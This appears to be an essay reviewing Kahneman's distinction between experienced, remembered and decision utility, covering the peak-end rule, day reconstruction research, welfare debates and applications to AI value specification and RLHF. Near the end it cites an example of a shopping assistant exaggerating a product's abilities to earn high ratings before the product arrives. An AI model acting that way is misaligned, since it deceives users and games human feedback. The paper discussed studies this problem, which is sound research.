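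This does not support adding up, though. People who received only a lollipop rated it 4.53 on a scale whose lowest point meant "neither happy nor unhappy", so they liked it, yet adding it to the Mars bar made almost no difference. The experiment is also quite different from the cold-water trials, because people rated the gifts immediately and receiving a sweet takes hardly any time. It limits how widely the peak-end rule applies but casts little doubt on the results about pain.

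Much more evidence from daily life is now available. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 reports of momentary happiness from 1,889 people, who answered four or five times a day for four weeks. At the end, participants said how happy they were in general. Some also rated their happiness over the four weeks, and others estimated their average answer. For all three questions, the best predictor was the actual average of the person's momentary reports. The happiest and the last moments added a little to the prediction of general happiness, with standardised weights of 0.13 and 0.14 against 0.52 for the average. When people estimated their average answer, these moments added nothing detectable, but the happiest day and the happiest week still improved the prediction.

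So people can report their average feelings fairly well when asked for it. But everyone in this study looked back on about the same length of time, so it could not test duration neglect. It also compared people with one another, rather than comparing each person's own experiences. Happier people may well recall being happier even if each of them misjudges which of their own two holidays was better.

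Scharbert and colleagues also found that people recalled more happiness than they had reported on average in the moment, and interpreted this as exaggeration. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024), in *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, give a reason to doubt that. Their 399 participants rated both good and bad feelings higher for a whole week than for its days on average. But when they rated each day again from memory at the end of the week, they gave lower ratings than they had at the time. If memory inflated feelings in general, these ratings should have gone up. People may summarise a week differently from a day, in which case a gap between a summary and an average of moments does not by itself prove that anyone misremembered.

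It also matters how long after an event people are asked about it. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews the evidence and reports that the influence of peaks and ends weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, as people rely more on general knowledge about it. It also describes a study in which people judging whole days largely ignored the ending. The best predictor of their judgments was an average that weighted each part of the day by how long it lasted. People can evidently take account of how much of a day they spent feeling bad, even if they neglect how long a single procedure took.

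### Whether choosing the longer trial is a mistake

Ignoring duration led to a bad choice only if the longer trial had no compensating advantage. The experimenters looked for one and found none. In interviews, the students did not say they wanted to endure more pain, and they never described the last half-minute as pleasant. All of them took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. Relief could not explain the choice either, since it was more intense after the short trial.

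Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to leave a hand in the slowly warming water. They did not test this, but other experiments support their view. People almost always choose the short trial when they see descriptions of a short and a long one side by side, but most rate the long one better when they judge the same descriptions one at a time. One student, after comparing the lengths of his two trials, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The preference for the longer trial therefore seems to depend on not comparing the two directly.

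This is good evidence that the students made a mistake by their own standards, but it applies only to choices that people make from memory. Someone booking a flight can see that one journey takes two hours and another nine, and doesn't have to rely on how the last flight felt.

Mitrouchev suggests a different defence of the students, that a better memory belongs in the sum, just as the pleasure of the safari slides did. In the worked example, the extra half-minute adds about 194 points of unpleasantness. If recalling the long trial were one point less unpleasant than recalling the short one, a student would have to spend more than three minutes recalling it to make up for this. Few people will think about a cold hand for that long, but a woman may think about a difficult birth for many hours. Whether the longer episode is worth it then depends on how often she remembers it and how much each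 memory hurts, which cannot be learned from a single rating soon afterwards.

This defence still adds up moments, but over a longer period. A more radical view, which Mitrouchev quotes from Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden, treats life as "the accumulation of a stock of good and bad memories", like a photograph album. Someone who valued this stock for its own sake could reasonably choose the longer trial, which left the less unpleasant memory, even if they never recalled it. But this view replaces experienced utility with a different standard, and there is no sign that the students had it in mind. They seem to have picked the memory they disliked less and assumed that it came from the less painful trial.

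In medicine, the two ways of choosing create a dilemma about consent. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had been through both versions of a procedure would choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues do not say which preference a doctor should follow. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that a better memory could bring patients back for useful screening, but argues that a doctor who prolongs pain without telling the patient fails to respect their autonomy. Telling the patient might remove the effect, but nobody has tested this. Armitage also says that return rates in the colonoscopy trial were significantly higher, but this is true only of the adjusted figures, so the evidence for the benefit that would justify the extra pain is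 weaker than he suggests.

In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments all involved short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A job or a marriage lasts for years, mixes good and bad, and changes with what the person does. The cold-water paper also allowed that duration may matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect.

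Mitrouchev goes further and argues that there is little significant evidence of a gap between decision utility and experienced utility. He says that showing people chose wrongly requires knowing what they would have chosen if they had been able to maximise their experienced utility, which is usually unknown. He cites a study of British households by Akay and colleagues, which found that most people's choices were consistent with maximising their reported well-being.

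The cold-water experiment is an exception to Mitrouchev's argument, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. A person minimising pain would therefore choose the short trial, and the side-by-side comparisons come close to supplying the missing evidence about what people choose when they can see the difference. Households' choices could also match their well-being on average even if people regularly made errors in particular kinds of choice. And if well-being is measured by a survey answer rather than a record of moments, people may make the same errors in the answer as in the choice. Mitrouchev's argument is stronger on how common such errors are. The experiment shows that people can choose more pain than they need to, but it doesn't show how often they do so when they choose a career or a place to live.

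## The case for people's own judgements and choices

When Kahneman began this work, he took experience to be the reality and people's later judgements of it to be biased reports. Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover listening to a symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end, which makes a shocking noise. The noise can ruin only the memory, because the listener has already enjoyed half an hour of music, though people say that such an ending ruins the whole experience. Kahneman thought much the same about life evaluation, or life satisfaction, which is a person's judgement of how well their life is going as a whole. In 1999, as Alexandrova notes, he wrote that policy should aim to raise objective happiness rather than satisfaction. He expected studies of experience to give quite different results from the usual surveys of life satisfaction. They did, and the differences eventually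 made him doubt his own standard.

### Reconstructing a day

The most direct way to study experience in daily life is experience sampling. A device prompts people at random times to record what they are doing and how they feel. But this is expensive, interrupts people repeatedly, and rarely catches brief or uncommon events. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the day reconstruction method as a cheaper substitute. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and write down when each began and ended. For each episode, they report what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate twelve feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The researchers hoped that going through the day in order would bring back specific memories, so that participants would rely less on general beliefs about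 what such a day is like.

They tried the method on 1,018 employed women in Texas and analysed the answers of the 909 who had worked the day before. On average the women listed 14 episodes of about an hour each. The table shows their average ratings for some of the activities. Positive feeling combines happiness, warmth and enjoyment, and negative feeling combines six other ratings, including frustration and worry.

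| Activity | Positive feeling | Negative feeling | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 4.59 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Watching television | 4.19 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Looking after children | 3.86 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 6.9 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 1.6 |

Company also made a difference. Positive feeling averaged 4.36 with friends, 3.52 with a boss and 3.41 alone.

The integral requires ratings and durations. If someone replaced an hour of commuting with an hour of socialising, and each felt as it usually does, the score for that hour (positive minus negative feeling) would rise from 2.56 to 4.02. Over sixteen waking hours, this would raise the day's average by about 0.09.

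The method still relies on memory, though only of yesterday. The best evidence that it works is that the women's ratings of tiredness fell and then rose over the day, as they do in experience sampling, whereas most people would guess that tiredness rises steadily. In earlier surveys of general beliefs, people put time with their children at the top of the list of enjoyable activities, but these women's ratings of the previous day put childcare near the bottom.

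Women with higher incomes were more satisfied with their lives but felt hardly any better during the day. The logarithm of household income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only at 0.05 with positive minus negative feeling. Married women were slightly more satisfied than divorced women, who reported slightly better moods. Sleep quality correlated about equally with satisfaction (0.28) and mood (0.30).

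These results surprised the researchers. If people's standards rise with their circumstances, as in Kahneman's satisfaction treadmill, income should matter more for mood than for satisfaction. The researchers found that it mattered more for satisfaction. Their explanation is that a question about life as a whole reminds rich people that they are rich, which they seldom think about on an ordinary day.

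Kahneman later summed up this research by saying that life satisfaction mostly follows conventional success, while happiness depends mainly on the people one is with. The figures support that summary only loosely. The correlation of 0.20 between income and life satisfaction means that income accounts for 4% of the variation in life satisfaction. People also tend to see friends when they are free, so some of their good mood may come from having time off.

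### What Kahneman gave up

By 2005 Kahneman no longer thought that life evaluation was merely a flawed measure of experience. Kahneman and Riis wanted researchers to measure both, because evaluations influence decisions and because people care deeply about the narrative of their lives. They cite a study in which people's wish to repeat a holiday depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, not on how much they had enjoyed it at the time.

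In November 2018 Kahneman told the economist Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that one reason he had left the field was that he was interested in maximising experience, whereas people seemed to want to maximise their satisfaction with themselves and their lives. He said much the same to the newspaper Haaretz that year: "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman people don't want to be happy*, 2019). He thought people cared much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives.

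Kahneman told Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, in an interview at a wellbeing conference in July 2022, that he "gave up on happiness as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation in its place. People want "a good story for their life", he said, so his theory of wellbeing did not correspond to what they wanted for themselves. He was "totally puzzled and baffled", and moved on to other things. *Wellbeing policy what lessons from the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman*, a tribute in Economics Observatory, reports instead that he eventually came to think life satisfaction the best measure. Unless he changed his mind again before his death in 2024, his own account is the better evidence.

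Kahneman gave two reasons for thinking that people want a good story. First, the things that predict life satisfaction are goals that many people pursue and judge one another by. Second, people would not know how to maximise experience, because they keep only memories of it. The first reason is evidence about what people want, and it bears on their wellbeing only if people are better off when they get what they want. The second shows that good experience is hard to pursue, which does not make it unimportant.

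### Learning about one's life afterwards

Alexandrova objects to adding up moments on grounds that do not depend on what most people want. She argues that people learn some information relevant to their wellbeing only in retrospect, so their reports at the time cannot include it. She borrows an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which a woman lives happily with a partner who is using her and hides it well. When the woman finds out, she may decide that she was happy in those years but not doing well, or that she was not even happy. Her distress will lower her ratings from then on, but the earlier ratings stay as high as they were, and the sum leaves out her new opinion of those years.

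Alexandrova defends such revisions by starting from the usual reason for asking people about their own wellbeing, that each person is the best judge of it. A researcher who accepts this has no good reason to stop people from reconsidering when they learn something new.

The example counts more clearly against the sum of moments than in favour of life evaluation. If the woman never finds out, she may report high satisfaction every year until she dies. Someone who still thinks she was badly off must have in mind something that neither measure records, perhaps that she wanted an honest partner and did not have one. That is a reason to ask whether people's preferences are satisfied. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) recommends that economists do so. He denies that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures. He also argues that happiness should not replace preference satisfaction,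 because the notion is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious, though he allows that information about happiness is sometimes useful.

Answers about life satisfaction are also easy to sway. *Utility and Happiness* (Kimball and Willis, 2023) describes an experiment in which students reported how satisfied they were with life and how often they went on dates. The two answers correlated at 0.1 when the life satisfaction question came first and at 0.7 when the dating question came first, presumably because the dating question had made students think about their love lives.

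Comparisons between countries raise a similar doubt. Kahneman and Riis point out that the French reported much lower life satisfaction than Americans. The gap was about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans. The French also described themselves as less healthy, yet they lived three years longer. Across 18 rich countries, average self-rated health correlated at 0.85 with average life satisfaction but not at all with life expectancy. The French may just answer surveys more negatively. Kahneman and Riis would therefore trust a measure of experience when comparing countries, but they add that dissatisfaction within a country may matter more than mood, because it leads to social movements.

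Alexandrova accepts that later judgements can be unreliable, and proposes choosing the measure to suit its purpose. For a colonoscopy, where the aim is to spare patients needless pain, the sum of moments may be the right measure. In the courts and prisons, fairness matters more than how anyone feels. To decide whether disabled people need more social workers, she suggests showing people the record of their own moments and letting them revise it in light of their values. This goes some way towards making the "separate value judgment" that Kahneman and colleagues left to others, and gives the people concerned a say in it.

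### Giving up pleasant days

Kimball and Willis agree with Kahneman that psychologists can measure how people feel, but they deny that those feelings show how well off people are. For them, utility is the extent to which people get what their choices show they want, including what they want to happen after their death. They argue that people often give up a pleasant state of mind, day after day, for some other goal, "knowingly and without regret".

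The students who chose the longer cold-water trial do not fit that description, because many had not noticed which trial was longer. Kimball and Willis point instead to the millions of people who migrate each year from poor countries to rich ones. Many leave a close community where they have some standing for a place where they start at the bottom and cannot speak the language. But some migrants no doubt expect to feel better in the end, so their choice does not show that they want anything besides good feelings. A clearer case would be a man who could afford help but nurses his dying mother himself, expecting the months to be miserable, and never regrets it.

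Kimball and Willis also have a theory of why feelings are a poor guide to lasting gains. They propose that happiness at any time has two parts:

$$\text{happiness} = \text{elation} + \text{baseline mood}$$

Elation is a short-lived response to news about how one's life will go, while baseline mood responds to lasting circumstances. Suppose a woman gets a permanent pay rise. Her delight at the news fades within a few weeks, but she still buys things she could not afford before and would not willingly give them up. If we value the rise by adding up her happiness, we count those weeks of delight and any change in her baseline mood, whereas her choices reflect the value to her of having the money every year.

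The theory could explain why Americans' reported happiness showed no clear upward trend over fifty years in which their incomes grew dramatically. Kimball and Willis argue that people today would be unwise to trade their circumstances for those of fifty years earlier, and conclude that utility has risen. Nobody can make that trade, so their conclusion rests on a judgement about what well-informed people would choose. They treat mood as one good among others, and think people may reasonably sacrifice it, as they may sacrifice health, for something they value more.

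The two economists also do not treat every choice as evidence of what a person prefers. Someone who buys a car believing that it uses little fuel, and regrets it on learning that it uses a lot, has not shown a preference for inefficient cars. One of the economists admits that he used to buy books without considering how unlikely he was to read them. They therefore propose to measure utility by what people would choose if they knew the facts and had thought through the relevant reasoning.

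### Replies on behalf of happiness

Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010), in *Welfare as Happiness*, think that defenders of preference satisfaction who make such corrections are implicitly relying on happiness as the measure of welfare. People often choose things that fail to make them happy, and these defenders "launder" the mistakes out of their account. Bronsteen and colleagues argue that the corrected account is credible only when the remaining preferences are those that do make people happy, and that it would then be simpler to measure happiness.

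They test their view on a woman who suffers through a marathon and declares at the finish that it was absolutely worth it. Her remark is compatible with adding up the value of moments, because she may have enjoyed the struggle and will probably remember the race with pleasure for years. To remove these benefits, they suppose the race contained more pain than pleasure and that she dies at the finish from an unrelated condition. They think most people would then agree that running it did not improve her life. If she insisted before dying that it had, they would not take her word for it, any more than they would accept a torture survivor's claim to be better off for having been tortured. They count her satisfaction at the finish as a good moment, but they don't think her judgement determines the value of the earlier hours.

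The comparison with torture is not quite fair. The survivor's obvious need to find some value in what happened gives us a reason to distrust the claim, whereas the runner chose the race, trained for months and knew that it would hurt. The argument about laundering works only against choices that people make in order to feel good, since those can fail to make them feel good. But the man who nursed his mother knew the facts and regretted nothing, so laundering that removes only mistakes would not remove his preference. Bronsteen and colleagues could discard it only by assuming that nothing but happiness makes a life better for the person living it, which is the point in dispute. Their more modest claim is easier to accept. Almost every theory of wellbeing gives some weight to how people feel, so policymakers have reason to measure feelings whichever theory is right.

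At the 2022 conference, the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan challenged Kahneman, arguing that people's goals may not be the best basis for choosing a measure because people are bad at predicting how they will feel. He had also asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, and 60% would choose life satisfaction, while 40% would rather be happy from day to day. Dolan acknowledged that the students were not a representative sample, but if anything like 40% of people prefer day-to-day happiness, Kahneman was wrong to speak as if people all wanted the same thing. The survey cannot show that happiness is the better standard, because it too relies on people's goals.

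Kahneman replied that he had meant long-term decisions, and that he did not know what it would mean to maximise experience over the long term. Yet one of his own puzzles, from the late 1970s, supports Dolan. It concerns someone who has a painful injection every day and never gets used to it. People would pay different amounts to cut the number of injections from 20 to 15 and from 10 to 5, although either change spares them five equally painful injections. They know all the facts, so if this is a mistake, information alone will not correct it. Kimball and Willis would have to rely on people working out that the two reductions spare them the same amount of pain, and then caring about it.

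### Stating what a policy or an AI system should promote

The dispute matters in practice when someone has to write down a goal for others to pursue, which people who work on AI call value specification. The goal usually has to refer to something measurable. Choices measure decision utility, ratings given afterwards measure remembered utility, and reports made in the moment measure instant utility. Which action looks best can depend on which measure is used, as it did in the cold-water experiment.

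In 2010 Andreas Knabe and colleagues used the day reconstruction method and found that unemployed people were about as happy over a day as employed people. They were less happy during each activity, but they spent less time working, which people tend not to enjoy. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and many are desperate to find a job. A government that aimed only to raise average mood would therefore see little benefit in helping them find work. The benefit would be large if the aim were to raise life satisfaction or to help people get what they seek.

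Similar problems arise in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people often give this feedback before seeing how things turn out, relying on predictions that the system itself may have distorted. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates what a product can do may get a high rating before the product arrives. The paper proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to people before they give feedback, and argues mathematically that this generally serves users better.

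In Kahneman's terms, this replaces a forecast with something closer to remembered utility. Both this comparison and the warning that follows from it are inferences. Hindsight corrects false expectations, but people looking back on a long experience may still neglect how long it lasted. The paper's definition of utility is a sum over time, like Kahneman's total. But it discounts later rewards, and the rewards depend on the user's preferences, which may be for things other than good feelings.

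Developers who learn from people's choices also have to assume something about how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two such assumptions. The partial-return model assumes that a person shown two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards. The regret model assumes that they prefer the one that departs less from the best available course. Suppose a car pays a toll to join the right road in one clip and drives the wrong way for free in the other. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the second clip because it avoids the toll, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first because the car takes the better route.

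Without any training, the participants tended to choose as the regret model predicts, so a system that assumed they were adding up rewards would misread what they valued. The researchers could also train people to follow a given model, and the choices those people then made in a different task gave a more accurate estimate of the intended rewards. Training makes choices easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that either model describes what is good for people. Kahneman's distinction between choosing and experiencing suggests that a developer could infer people's preferences perfectly and still not know how the results would feel, though this too is an inference from the two bodies of work.

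Other researchers have applied Kahneman's concept to AI systems. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines a study in which Ren and colleagues tried to measure the "experienced utility" of language models, without claiming that the models are conscious. They inserted transcripts of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked it which of two conversations had made it "more happy / less sad" and had it rate each one from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47. Williams objects that tests like these do not adequately distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Kahneman's definitions raise a further difficulty, because both measures rely on an overall verdict on a finished conversation. Even if the models had such states, the answers would measure remembered utility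 rather than the moment-by-moment experience that Edgeworth wanted to record.
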